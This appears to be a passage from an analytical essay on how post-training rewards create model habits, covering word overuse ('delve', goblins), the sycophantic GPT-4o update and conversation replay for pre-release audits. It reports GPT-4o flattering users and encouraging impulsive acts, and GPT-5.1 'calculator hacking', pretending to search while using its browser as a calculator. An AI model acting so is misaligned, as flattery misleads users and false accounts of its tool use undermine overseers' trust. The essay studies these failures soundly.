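OpenAI then removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data containing creature words. Using both is a reasonable fix, but if the model stops mentioning goblins, it will be unclear which change worked. To find out, OpenAI would have to train one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered. OpenAI reports no such runs, so the claim that the reward caused the habit is plausible but unproven.

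*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes part of a reward to study how policies pick up a judge's preference, such as a liking for a particular animal, from the judge's scores. The researchers scored every response with two judges that had different preferences, then split the reward into the average of the two scores and the remainder. Policies trained only on the average still learned the required format, but not the preference. The preference transferred through the remainder, which made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. OpenAI could similarly remove any reward for goblins by scoring an edited copy of each output, the method suggested earlier for exclamation marks.

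### "Delve" and human feedback

An earlier chatbot habit, the overuse of certain words, also appeared in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common since 2020 without an obvious reason. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words by 2024. They identified 21 such words that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did when writing abstracts.

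The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the original training data is an unlikely cause. A comparison of national varieties of English did not support commentators' suggestion that "delve" came from the English of Nigerian annotators. In a small experiment with raters in India, Juzek and Ward found no overall preference for abstracts with the words. Raters tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because the word was already notorious.

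Juzek and Ward (2025) returned to the question with a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the versions of Llama 3.2 3B from before and after post-training each continue 9,853 abstracts. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of more than 8,000%, but that percentage is very imprecise because 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two occurrences in the first model's text. The later model uses these words more often, but the increase can't be attributed to human feedback alone because that model had also received instruction tuning and safety training.

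Evidence was still missing on whether annotators prefer these words. To test this, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts of nearly equal length, with many of the words in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding nearly half of the participants. The remaining participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

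This evidence that the feature correlates with preference labels is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01 by treating every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The paper calls this result highly significant because it tests the difference from zero instead of from 50%.

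A preference this small, if real, would be easy to overlook but could still matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points, which training can turn into a conspicuous habit if β is small. Juzek and Ward did not have Meta's preference data and did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether this happened to Llama.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

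In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes included new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

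Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased it further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

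Rolling back to the previous version restored more balanced behaviour, which is strong evidence that the update caused the sycophancy. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI published no comparison of the rewards given to agreeable and less agreeable answers, and no rates of sycophancy before and after the update.

The case also shows how a test on real users can miss a spurious feature. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. However, if people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well on such a test for the same reason that it earned a high reward in training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and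 launched the model.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI now avoids some of these problems by taking recent conversations, deleting the last response and having a new model write a replacement (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Comparing goblin counts this way would have removed the main doubt about the 175% rise, because both models would have answered the same messages.

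The best-known behaviour found with this method is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks this behaviour among others. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, but replaying conversations cannot confirm that training rewards caused it.

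Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, up from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. None of their 20 categories covered vocabulary, so the study would not have caught the goblins either, although counting a word is much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive.

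Investigators can learn some things about a habit only from real use, such as how it varies among the settings users choose and how often rare behaviour occurs. OpenAI found the link to the Nerdy setting by looking at this variation. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI still doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000.

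In live data, misbehaviour rates for the median category varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although very large changes were more often associated with a new model. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a deployment. An investigator who compares only the weeks just before and after a launch could mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of training.

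### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the replays correctly predicted which would misbehave less often. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Counting words would avoid one source of error because it doesn't require judging a model's intentions.

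OpenAI had added a line to Codex's instructions telling GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted by PC Gamer. The company then published a command that removes the line. This allows outsiders to run an unusual experiment, in which they compare the same tasks with and without the line to measure how much it suppressed the model's habit of mentioning creatures.

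All these tests examine the policy. Checking the claims about the score would require the Nerdy reward and the outputs that Codex compared, and checking the cause would require the fine-tuning data and new training runs. OpenAI published its conclusions without these materials. An outsider could write a substitute scorer from the published Nerdy prompt and test whether it gives higher scores to outputs that mention goblins, or train an open model with that scorer and see whether goblins spread. A positive result would support OpenAI's explanation, but the original reward might still have scored only the playful writing around the goblins more highly.
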